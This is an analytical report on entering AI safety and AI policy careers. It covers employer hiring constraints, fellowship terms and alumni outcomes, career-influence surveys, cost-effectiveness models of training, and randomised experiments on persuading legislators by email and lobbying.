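AI is making some employers less willing to hire junior technical staff. Teams at frontier AI companies told MATS Research that AI agents could now build entire features, and some said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they recognised and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the AI produced, and someone then had to rewrite it.

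The employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected more demand for people who can choose promising research, exercise strategic judgement, direct AI systems and deal with other people. They also expected to need more staff to support researchers, manage projects across several organisations and explain technical work to policymakers.

These interviews provide no comparable evidence about junior policy or operations jobs, but a similar change seems likely wherever the work consists of routine writing. If an AI can summarize a bill in a minute, a think tank has less reason to hire a graduate to do it and more reason to hire someone who will notice when the summary gets the bill wrong. An assistant who also meets staff from other offices and remembers what they care about is harder to replace.

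The forecasts deserve some caution. When a reader asked MATS how well its 2024 report on hiring had held up, the interviewer replied that nobody had formally checked. If employers all stopped hiring juniors, they could also create a shortage of supervisors in five years, because today's juniors would be the ones supervising by then.

AI has already changed how people apply for jobs. Recruiters in the study of generalists described CVs that matched the advertisement too exactly to seem authentic, and some applicants couldn't discuss their supposed experience when a recruiter called. As good written applications become easier to produce, employers learn less from them and have a stronger reason to choose someone they already know.

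### The applicants' side

Many applicants find it hard to believe that the field is short of people. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why candidates with excellent credentials still struggled to find jobs if the problems were so urgent and many organisations had plenty of money. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, answered that applicants often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that organisations can't manage many new people at once.

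Nick wasn't persuaded. He argued that an employer with 300 good applicants can, and does, choose somebody who needs no training. But during the pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. If AI safety is just as urgent, its organisations should do the same.

The comparison has some force, but many technology companies later laid off thousands of the people they had hired, and a charity with ten employees has much less room for mistakes. Another participant in the discussion made a simpler complaint, comparing 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement may describe the food accurately, but people who travelled across the city and couldn't get the dish will still be annoyed.

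The two professionals who studied generalists later interviewed another 18 experienced people who were trying to enter the field, along with 7 organisation leaders and recruiters. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the 18 at some point felt they couldn't keep trying. Most of the 18 came forward after reading the first article about barriers to entry, so the sample probably includes too few people who found a job easily.

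The employers' accounts from this second round partly support the applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for one job. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each hiring round looked ready to advance immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most jobs attract no more than five suitable people. Candidates may look better on paper than they turn out to be, which may partly explain the difference. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

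The number of applications also exaggerates the number of people available, because the same people apply for many jobs. Suppose 600 people all apply for the same 30 jobs, and employers consider only 20 of them good enough. Every employer sees 20 good candidates, but once those 20 have accepted jobs, ten jobs are still vacant and the other 580 people have been rejected for all 30. Employers can therefore be short of suitable people even while most applicants are constantly rejected.

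A lot of applicants' effort also goes to waste. If 600 people each apply for the same 30 jobs and each application takes four hours, they spend 72,000 hours in total, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. Some participants in the discussion that Nick started proposed that employers stop accepting applications after a fixed number, such as the first 70. That would save a lot of time, but it would favour people who can apply on the first day.

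### Why jobs stay vacant

The most common explanation is that applicants lack context. A shortage of people who understand the main arguments about AI risk would be easy to end, because BlueDot has already taught thousands of people and its introductory course is free and takes only 30 hours. So employers either want something that a course can't easily teach, such as judgement about which projects matter, or overlook people who already know enough.

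Some evidence suggests that employers overlook capable people. Several interviewees who described hiring said they asked about things like attendance at community events, which is a better measure of familiarity with the community than of competence. One person with more than 20 years in public health reported hearing repeatedly that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety, although public health workers constantly have to act on poor information. In the first round of the generalists' study, one organisation described hiring a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety, learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's effectiveness. This case shows that a lack of context need not be a lasting obstacle, though not that most outsiders would do as well.

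The shortage of managers is a more convincing explanation because it accounts for how an organisation can have money, vacancies and good applicants and still fail to grow. It also strengthens the case for hiring experienced managers who aren't researchers. Nick concluded that funders should pay for more middle managers and better training. This would probably help most with jobs such as events and recruitment, where a manager from another industry already knows the work. It would help less where the supervisor has to judge whether an experiment makes sense, which is what most of the employers in the MATS study described.

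Employers' reliance on referrals probably makes good candidates look scarcer than they are. Nearly all the participants in the first round of the generalists' study said or implied that they usually hired through personal connections. This is a sensible way to avoid a bad hire, because a colleague who has worked with someone for a year knows far more about them than an interviewer can learn in an hour. But an employer who hires this way sees only people its contacts know, so it may miss the strongest candidate.

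None of these studies compared the later performance of people hired through contacts with that of people who simply applied, so they don't show whether referrals lead to better staff. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed suggested ways to give applicants they don't know a fairer chance, such as a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship. Trials of that length suit students much better than parents with full-time jobs.

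The last explanation is that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for everything else. Kairos and Constellation estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven fellowships for other kinds of work would train around 300. The larger figure includes people who do policy research, so this isn't a comparison of technical and non-technical careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes a guess that governance and policy fellowships alone train several hundred people a year. Anyone who completes two fellowships in a year may also be counted twice.

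Whether 300 is too few depends on the number of jobs. Kairos and Constellation thought that a few hundred people held generalist jobs and a few thousand worked as researchers, so the training places are roughly in proportion to the people already employed. They match job advertisements less closely. Research fellowships train about seven or eight times as many people as the other programmes, but only two to three times as many advertisements list research skills as operations skills. Vacancies are the better guide to what employers need now, so the field probably trains too few generalists.

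More training places won't necessarily fill the vacancies. Employers mostly say they lack experienced people, and a three-month programme can't turn a new graduate into an experienced chief of staff. It could do much more for a hospital administrator with 15 years of management experience, who may need only some knowledge of AI safety and a few people in the field willing to recommend them.

An experienced manager or former congressional aide who learns about AI safety will therefore often be hard to replace, while a recent graduate applying for a popular junior job will usually have rivals who are nearly as good. But the surveys can't show how close the second-best candidate is to the best for a particular vacancy. The employer knows how long the job has been open and how the other finalists did in the work test, so someone with an offer can learn more by asking the employer than from these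 studies.

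## Courses and fellowships: what they offer and what became of participants

Outsiders who want the experience and contacts that AI safety employers ask for usually start with a course or a fellowship. A course takes a few hours a week alongside a job, while a fellowship pays for several months of supervised work, often close to the people who hire. The best-known fellowships reject nearly all applicants.

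### What the programmes offer

BlueDot Impact offers a free 30-hour introductory course and, in November 2026, was also taking applications for courses on governing frontier AI and on strategy for artificial general intelligence, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). GovAI runs a free 12-week American policy course, with three hours of reading and two hours of evening sessions each week. It admits only people who already work in US government or think tanks, so it suits officials who want to learn about AI better than outsiders seeking a government job.

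Research fellowships are the next step for many people. GovAI's fellows spend three months in London or Washington working on a supervised project, attending seminars and meeting people who work in the field. London has two tracks. Fellows on the research track choose a question and write about it, while those on the applied track do a practical project that GovAI or a partner organisation has proposed. Past projects listed in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* include organising a series of events, designing a training programme for policymakers and automating an organisation's internal work.

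IAPS has a similar pair of tracks. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks working with a mentor, in Washington, in London or at home. Applied fellows have run policy workshops and helped to evaluate grant applications. IAPS doesn't expect technical expertise or policy experience, but it looks for good judgement and fluency in the AI topics it covers. *ERA:AI Winter 2027 Fellowship* describes a fellowship in Cambridge for researchers and entrepreneurs that includes a governance track.

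Placement programmes put people directly into policy jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the terms for 2027. Fellows train part time from January to March while keeping their jobs, look for a host in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. The host directs their work and Horizon pays their salary. Horizon accepts historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers, but expects applicants to know their area of technology. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks.

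TechCongress places people only in Congress, and only US citizens can apply. It first sought people with science or engineering backgrounds. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) explains that it now also considers experience in law or in running programmes. TechCongress has chosen climate and energy, government services and science policy as focus areas for its 2027 fellowship, so a fellow may do little work on AI. Talos Network prepares people for AI policy work in Europe and, like Horizon, concentrates on placements.

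The Tarbell Fellowship is for journalists and took applications for 2027–28 until 22 November. The Generator Residency, for field-builders, gives generalists three months to launch a new project. Larkin lists two programmes that came out of it: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and a Washington course for technical people moving into policy. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship is for students who run university groups.

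Mid-career people have more to lose from a gap between jobs, and several programmes now try to reduce that loss. Horizon's (2026) Career Accelerator provides money and contacts to people who need 3 to 12 months to move into AI policy. Horizon has also introduced a senior fellowship for 2027, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience. People who can't leave their jobs might prefer a part-time fellowship. *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes one in which each fellow tries to get one policy idea adopted.

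The table gives the terms for rounds advertised in 2026. The GovAI figure for Washington comes from GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, and the TechCongress figures come from an advertisement by TechCongress (2026).

| Programme | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London, applied track | 3 months | £12,000 |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 |
| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 in Washington or London |
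| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks | £10,000 |
| Horizon, junior fellow | 6 months | $78,000 base salary |
| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 base salary |
| Horizon, senior fellow | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 or more |
| TechCongress, early career | 10 months | $78,000 a year |
| TechCongress, mid-career | 12 months | $100,600 a year |
| FAS, part time | 5 months | $5,000 |

Horizon fellows also receive $17,000 towards benefits. TechCongress offers a smaller health insurance supplement and $500 for work clothes.

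Most applicants to these programmes are rejected. Larkin cites estimates that selective full-time research programmes in AI safety accept 3–10% of applicants, and part-time remote ones closer to 20%. GovAI's rate appears to be far lower. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and 81 fellows on its three-month programme, or about one for every 220 applications. The director's introduction gives the number of fellows as 74. Each person's odds are somewhat better than the ratio suggests, because GovAI took three cohorts that year and people can apply more than once.

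IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027. 80,000 Hours reports that one earlier round drew thousands of applications. If 2,000 people applied for 45 places, about 2% would be accepted, so it is risky to plan a career change around one of these fellowships without an alternative.

### Two possible routes

Suppose a lawyer in Chicago, an American citizen with six years at a commercial firm, decides in January 2027 to work on AI policy. The lawyer takes a BlueDot governance course in the evenings, then writes a short analysis of what counts as a reportable incident under California's SB 53. The analysis can count as evidence of the expertise Horizon wants, since Horizon accepts policy writing and serious self-study as well as work experience.

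If Horizon keeps the same calendar, the lawyer applies in August 2027, hears by the end of November, trains remotely from January 2028 and starts in Washington that summer, perhaps with a Senate committee. The process takes about 18 months, but the firm pays the lawyer's salary for nearly all of it. IAPS would be quicker, since an application in autumn 2027 could lead to a start in February 2028, but the lawyer would have to leave the firm for a three-month stipend with no job guaranteed at the end. Fellows can apply for extensions, and more than half of the last IAPS cohort stayed another 4 to 12 weeks.

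Lawyers do get these places. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Michael Endrias, a Howard University law student who had already worked in the Senate and written for the legal publication Lawfare. The Chicago lawyer should also apply directly for jobs, since an organisation such as the Institute for Law & AI may value six years of legal practice more than a fellowship.

An operations manager at a hospital in Leeds could take a different route, organising a few local meetups after the introductory course and then applying for GovAI's applied track. Selection for winter 2027 began with a written application and a 20-minute automated reasoning test, followed by a paid work test in August and an interview in September. On the same timetable a year later, the manager would start in London in January 2028 and might spend three months organising events for a partner such as the UK's AI Security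 Institute.

By April the manager would have a finished project and a reference from someone other employers in the field know. But the financial risk is considerable. The £12,000 is equivalent to £48,000 a year, but it lasts only three months, and a senior manager would probably be giving up a permanent job. GovAI first tried the applied track in summer 2026, so nobody yet knows where its fellows will be a year after finishing. The manager would do well to ask the hospital for unpaid leave and, in the meantime, to apply for jobs such as recruiting or events, some of which don't require a background in AI safety.

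### Where alumni went

Horizon reports the best results, with over 90% of its alumni moving into full-time jobs in policy or government and nearly all its fellows finding a host. It doesn't explain when it checked on alumni or how it counted those it couldn't reach. The percentage also includes alumni working on biotechnology and other subjects, so the share working on AI must be lower. Horizon placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and the start of the 2026 cohort, according to one of its job advertisements, and another 35 were due to follow in 2026. A programme this small can choose people whom Washington employers would have wanted anyway.

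TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 former fellows who became full-time congressional staff, out of 130 placed (27%). TechCongress also says, in an undated description on its job-board page, that over two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector. Both figures can be right, because a fellow who moves to a federal agency counts only towards the second. Neither measures work on AI safety, which isn't TechCongress's purpose. A former fellow who improves the website for food benefits may be doing valuable work that has no effect on catastrophic risk.

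GovAI uses a stricter definition and reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, which include AI safety work outside governance. The share doing something useful about AI risk is therefore probably higher than 60%. GovAI doesn't say how many alumni the percentage is based on or how many it couldn't trace. It recently built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which should make future figures more informative.

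GovAI also reports that 16 people completed its part-time policy course in 2025, and that 90% of those who answered a survey would strongly recommend it. People may recommend a course that did not lead them to change jobs. IAPS publishes examples of alumni and their employers, including RAND and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Applicants can learn from these examples which jobs are possible, but not how likely they are to get one.

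The broadest study, Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers nine fellowships, including GovAI, IAPS, Talos and Tarbell. Clay looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. A third of the profiles came from MATS, which is mainly technical, while only 12 came from IAPS and 21 from Tarbell. Clay did not publish separate retention figures for each programme, so a small programme could have low retention even though the overall figure is high.

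The 80% figure is probably too high for other reasons. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and, when a reader asked, described the method as "eyeballing it a bit". People who have left for another industry have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay could only find people who mentioned one. The sample also included people who hadn't finished their fellowships. Clay presented the figure as a rough indication and noted that MATS had found a similar share among its alumni.

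MATS's data have a similar weakness. Its survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, far fewer than the 218 MATS profiles that Clay found. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the survey, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that respondents' views on what MATS did for them are subjective. MATS trains mostly researchers, so the results would be weak evidence about a policy fellowship even if everyone had replied.

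Clay's data are more useful for showing how people move between fellowships. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. Thirteen people had moved between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. A former ERA fellow who goes on to GovAI and then joins a think tank appears among the successes of both programmes. Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% needed another fellowship, but one reader replied that some people take six months to change careers instead of three.

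In reply to another reader, Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, had joined companies that build frontier AI, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. Someone who thinks these companies make the world more dangerous might subtract those 30 from the total, and perhaps more for the harm they could do.

None of these figures measures how many people the fellowships added to the field. If GovAI's 60% applies to the 81 fellows of 2025, about 49 of them have governance jobs a year later. The fellowship added about 8 people if half of the 81 would have found such jobs without it, and about 32 if only a fifth would have. People who beat 200 other applicants tend to have good prospects, so the lower number is quite possible. In that case, GovAI may still have helped the 41 who would have found such jobs anyway, by making them better at their work or bringing them into the field sooner.

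### What people say influenced them

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people in the field about how they got there, and 329 responded. Asya Bergal, of the funder's capacity-building team, published the results. The respondents included staff of AI companies and of technical, policy and field-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. All were working on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, or seemed relatively likely to do so.

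The survey asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their current career path. They wrote their own answers, such as "my partner", instead of choosing from a list. The funder's staff sorted the answers into categories by hand, which Bergal acknowledges was somewhat subjective. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
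|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences, including regional ones | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% |
| The philosopher Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, including the forum LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| The philosopher Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 14 | 4% |
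| The philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

Between 9 and 11 people named each of the Effective Altruism Forum, the research organisation Redwood, the Future of Humanity Institute and the blogger Scott Alexander. About eleven other influences received five to seven mentions each, including MATS with six and AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online course that BlueDot ran, with five. MATS and BlueDot were both new in 2023 and have trained most of their participants since then, so these low numbers don't show that they are ineffective, and the survey is a poor guide to which programme a newcomer should choose in 2027.

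The answers show that deliberate recruitment can matter to people. Few respondents would have named a student group or a careers charity unprompted if careers depended only on chance, family and curiosity. But the 60% also depends on how much of the field the team pays for. When one funder supports most of the large programmes, many people will have attended something it funded, and some will name that even if it changed little.

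A programme can also be a major influence on someone's career without being necessary to it. One grantmaker whom Bergal quotes called a GovAI fellowship and a grant from Coefficient Giving very important, but would probably have reached AI governance eventually without them. They made the grantmaker useful much sooner, which is a real benefit but may be worth a year or two of work instead of a whole career. A survey that counts top-four influences gives the same weight to a gain of a year or two as to a gain of a whole career.

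### The people whom the survey missed

Even perfectly accurate answers couldn't show a programme's overall effect, because the survey left out people who considered this work and went elsewhere. Suppose a university group meets 1,000 students, and 82 of them later work on AI safety and credit the group. If 60 would have ended up there anyway through reading and friends, the group added 22 people. But if 100 would have joined without the group, and dull or unfriendly meetings put some of them off, the field has 18 fewer people because of the group, even though the survey would show the same 82 respondents.

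Telling the two cases apart would require knowing what happened to the other 918 students and to similar students who never met the group. Coefficient Giving instead began with people whose careers looked promising and asked them to look back. This creates a selection effect that asking more successful people would not remove.

The funder recognised the problem in its earlier survey. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that 217 people took part in 2020, all by invitation, and describes the results as "primarily data about success stories". Most invitations went to people whom the funder or its advisers already knew and expected to do a lot of good. This selection may further exaggerate the influence of funded programmes, since attending one is a way for a young person to become known to the funder.

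The 2020 results offer a little evidence about what puts people off. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, than for others. Some of these also had large positive effects overall. All the respondents had stayed involved to some extent, so the survey would miss people who disliked these organisations enough to leave, and would understate the damage.

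Rose also found that personal contact mattered a lot. Respondents divided credit among the few biggest influences on them, giving about 40% to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to books and articles, and 10% to groups and online forums. They attributed around half of the impact of all groups to university groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. Ambitious students at those four universities may always have been likelier to get the jobs that led to an invitation, so this result alone doesn't show that funders should support groups at similar universities.

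Bergal draws a stronger conclusion than the surveys can support. She argues that many people now being hired by organisations such as GovAI and RAND could found or help lead a top field-building organisation, and would do more good there. She says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and is relying on her own and her colleagues' intuitions. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, so she has wide experience to draw on, but she is also judging the value of her own work.

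### Early attempts to put a price on training

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model that compared field-building programmes by cost. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year: a year of technical safety research, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. In simplified form:

research years added = participants × (expected research with the programme − expected research without it)

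Expected research depends on how likely someone is to be doing safety research in each future year and how much useful work they would do. The model gives later years less weight. Dividing the total by the programme's cost lets readers compare, say, a summer course with a conference workshop.

As an invented example, suppose a course for 50 people costs $200,000 and raises each person's chance of a ten-year research career of average quality from 10% to 12%. It then adds 50 × 0.02 × 10 = 10 research years, or 50 per million dollars. The table shows how much the result depends on each assumption.

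| Change to the example | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 |
| 11% would have become researchers anyway | 25 |
| Each later year counts 20% less than the one before | 22 |
| The topic is ten times as relevant as average | 500 |

The centre's own estimates favoured events for established researchers over programmes for students, because the events cost little and reached people who could start useful work at once. But the estimates depend on how much a single event changes what a researcher does for years afterwards, which is very difficult to measure.

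Arb Research, a research consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams try out research projects, using a simpler measure: the cost of producing one additional researcher. Drawing partly on a survey of former participants, it estimated this cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000. It divided the cost per participant by the increase in the chance of becoming a researcher. If a place costs $1,500, an increase of ten percentage points gives $15,000 per researcher, five points gives $30,000 and one point gives $150,000. Former participants can't easily tell whether the camp raised their chances by ten points or by one.

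Neither method can be applied directly to policy careers. Two years of sound research are usually worth more than one, but two years in a Senate office may achieve nothing if no AI bill advances, or do harm if a bad one passes. A quality-adjusted policy year would need a value for each of those outcomes, and estimating those values is the main difficulty.

Policy jobs are also limited in number, so a trained applicant who gets a permanent post usually displaces another applicant. Horizon partly avoids this during the fellowship because it pays the salary and the host office gains an extra person, though this arrangement has critics. Once the fellow takes a permanent job, their impact again depends on how good the next applicant would have been.

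The later studies by GovAI and Clay improve on the models by recording where people went, so an evaluator no longer has to guess how many fellows stay for a year. They still don't show what the same people would have done without the programme, which the formula also requires.

Fellowships could estimate their effect on participants' careers fairly cheaply from their own application records. GovAI gives applicants a work test and an interview, so it presumably knows who narrowly missed a place. Suppose it followed the 50 people just above the cut-off and the 50 just below it. If 60% of those it admitted and 45% of those it rejected had governance jobs a year later, the fellowship probably raised the likelihood of having such a job by about 15 percentage points for people near the cut-off. With groups this small, a gap of that size could arise by chance, so GovAI would need to combine several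 years of results. It would also have to trace the people it turned down, who have less reason to reply.

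## Experiments on persuading legislators and advising on careers

People who narrowly win a place on a fellowship did slightly better in the selection tests than people who narrowly missed one, so they might have had slightly better careers even without the fellowship. Choosing fellows by lottery removes this problem. Suppose a fellowship has 200 good applicants for 100 places and picks the fellows at random. The winners and losers will be about equal, on average, in talent, ambition, savings and useful friends, and in qualities that nobody measured. If many more of the winners work in AI governance two years later, the fellowship probably caused most of the difference.

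Surveying the same people before and after an event is easier than running an experiment, but it gives weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes such a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. Listeners may change their answers because they were persuaded or because they want to please the speaker, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many did so for each reason.

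Random assignment has limits. Small groups can differ by chance, people may drop out, and a result from one place may not hold in another. Researchers also have to choose an outcome they can measure, which in experiments on legislators is usually a click, a social media post or public support for a bill. Any of these can happen without leading to a law that makes AI safer.

### Emails to legislators

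*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the work of an AI policy group. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. The control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these three types had one version that stressed economic and technological competition and another that stressed ethics. All six messages invited the office to a webinar.

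Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material or signed up for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. They concluded that stories work as well as expert information. The ethical messages also did as well as the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff say this was true regardless of party. Offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and money, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

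These percentage increases probably represent small absolute effects. In another email experiment with state legislators, about 3% clicked on a link. If 3% of offices would have responded to the control message, a 34% increase means about one more office in every hundred. Part of the gain may also come from the links themselves, since a story or fact sheet is more inviting than an organisation's website. The AI experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators now hear about AI often, so an email on the subject may not stand out as much.

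Emails that reliably get more views may not get more clicks. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* reports the experiment with the 3% click rate, in which 6,509 state legislators received emails about behavioural health in 2021. Legislators viewed 22.8% of the emails tailored with such evidence and 18.5% of the control emails. But they clicked on links in only 3.3% and 2.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 0.3% of all the legislators asked for a consultation. Democrats clicked about twice as often as Republicans, which is a warning for AI policy groups that want support from both parties.

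Common advocacy techniques can reduce interest. In *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change*, Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025) describe four randomised trials in which they emailed a climate fact sheet to American policymakers, with between 6,642 and 7,620 recipients in each trial. They tried three ways of making the message more persuasive: appealing to social norms, focusing on a number and using emotional language. In all four trials, more people clicked on the fact sheet when they received the plain control message.

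This may be consistent with the result on AI stories, because Loria and colleagues changed the wording around a fact sheet, while Schiff and Schiff offered some offices a story or fact sheet that others didn't get. Legislators may like having something concrete to read but dislike wording meant to persuade them. The sender may matter too. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, reports that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described their own experience of substance use. An AI policy researcher without such a story would do better to write plainly than to imitate one. A group with a long mailing list can test two versions of an email at almost no cost.

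### A year of contact with researchers

Policy researchers send useful material for months and answer questions about it, which a single email imitates poorly. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested a method closer to this work, called SCOPE, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers first ask legislative staff what they want to know, then write short fact sheets and email them under their own names so that legislators can reply directly.

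Scott and colleagues randomly chose 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails over about a year, while 1,016 others received none. They then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID for phrases associated with research. The legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more COVID posts with such phrases, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

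The effect was small in absolute terms. Over 16 months, legislators who got the emails wrote an average of 1.59 posts and the others wrote 1.36, a difference of about one post for every four legislators. Around 70% of legislators wrote no such posts. The researchers did not check whether the posts described the science correctly, so a legislator who misused a statistic counted as a success.

The emails also seem to have made legislators talk less about the need for new research. The article's abstract says legislators wrote 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing knowledge, but the results give a ratio of 0.31, which means 69% fewer. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who keep receiving research may think there is already enough of it. An institute that wants a legislature to fund AI safety research should probably ask for the money explicitly.

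Each mailing led, on average, to about two substantial contacts with a legislator or aide, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify. This may be the most useful result for a policy researcher, although the experiment didn't test it. Testifying before the right committee could have more influence than hundreds of social media posts. However, the control group had no comparable way to make contact, and nobody followed these conversations to see if they changed a bill.

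### Briefings from inside and outside the legislature

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, measured whether legislators publicly supported particular proposals, an outcome closer to policy. They ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 in two state legislatures, one in the Southeast with few staff and one in the Northeast with many. The experiments used real lobbyists and real proposals about veterans and universities.

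| Who provided the information | Legislators | How | Measure of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen advocate or a legislative staffer | 81 | Meetings | Cosponsoring a bill |
| A private college's lobbyist | 210 | Email | Tweeting |
| The same lobbyist, a year later | 206 | Email and post | Tweeting |
| The president of a college association | 196 | Email | Tweeting |

None of the three lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the first three experiments, legislators assigned to a lobbyist were 1 to 3 percentage points less supportive than the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth, no legislator in either group tweeted.

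The first experiment compared an outside advocate with an inside staffer. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had been an intern in the legislature and knew many of its members. The staffer worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus. Both gave the same information in private meetings, each to a different set of randomly chosen legislators. Each legislator heard about four of the 16 veterans' bills. The advocate met 22 of 24 legislators and the staffer met 25 of 29, so lack of access doesn't explain the advocate's failure.

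Legislators assigned to the staffer were over 10 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill than those in the control group. But the effect fell to 4 points when Camp and colleagues used a regression to adjust for differences between the bills. By chance, two bills that were popular anyway had come up too often in the staffer's briefings.

For example, suppose 40% of legislators will cosponsor a popular bill and 10% an unpopular one, whatever anyone tells them. If 75 of the staffer's 100 briefings are about the popular bill, about 32.5% of them will be followed by a cosponsorship. If the control group is split evenly between the two bills, its rate will be 25%. The briefings will appear to have raised cosponsorship by 7.5 points even though they had no effect. The regression avoids this error by comparing legislators who were briefed on a bill with legislators who weren't briefed on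 the same bill.

The 4-point figure is therefore the one to use. It also fits an earlier experiment with the same staffer in the same legislature, in which similar briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. A 4-point increase means one extra cosponsor for every 25 times a legislator was due to hear about a bill, or about five extra cosponsors in the whole experiment. Nine of the 16 bills became law, but the experiment can't show whether the extra cosponsors helped.

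### Whether to work inside or outside government

Camp and colleagues think nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates. This would support 80,000 Hours' view that decision makers often defer to staff, and would be a reason for someone whose main skill is explaining policy to prefer a government job. But the experiment compared only one staffer with one advocate. Random assignment made their audiences similar, but the two could still have differed in charm, experience or skill at explaining a bill. A convincing test would need many staffers and many advocates.

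The result may not apply to most congressional aides either, because they work for a member of one party, unlike a caucus staffer whom both parties trust. That trust may also depend on the staffer not promoting a cause, so someone who takes a staff job to push for AI regulation could lose the trust that made the job attractive.

In all four experiments, the lobbyists were promoting proposals whose content was largely settled. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists might do more by getting a subject onto the agenda, helping to draft a bill or winning over a committee chair. AI policy institutes do much of their work at these earlier stages, which none of the four experiments tested.

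Tweets are also a crude measure of influence. In the third experiment, legislators supported the proposals 2.4% of the time if the college lobbyist had contacted them in neither year, 3.2% if contacted in one year and 1.2% if contacted in both. With so few tweets, a lobbyist could change several minds in private without any visible effect. Camp and colleagues also cite another team's experiment, in which lobbying raised public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the legislator's aide out to dinner.

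According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three full-time advisers at the campaign group ControlAI gathered 125 signatures from British parliamentarians in sixteen months. They signed a public statement recognising that AI could cause human extinction and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI did not choose its targets at random, so some signatories may have held these views already. Still, someone had to write the statement and ask them to sign it, and campaigners who can look for sympathetic politicians have an easier task than those who must persuade a random sample.

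Camp and colleagues also compared a briefing with no briefing. An applicant for a staff job has to compare their own briefings with those the next-best candidate would give. If any competent staffer would raise support by 4 points, the applicant adds nothing by doing the same, but the job is still worth taking if they would notice a flaw in an AI bill that the other candidate would miss.

### Messages about AI risk for the public

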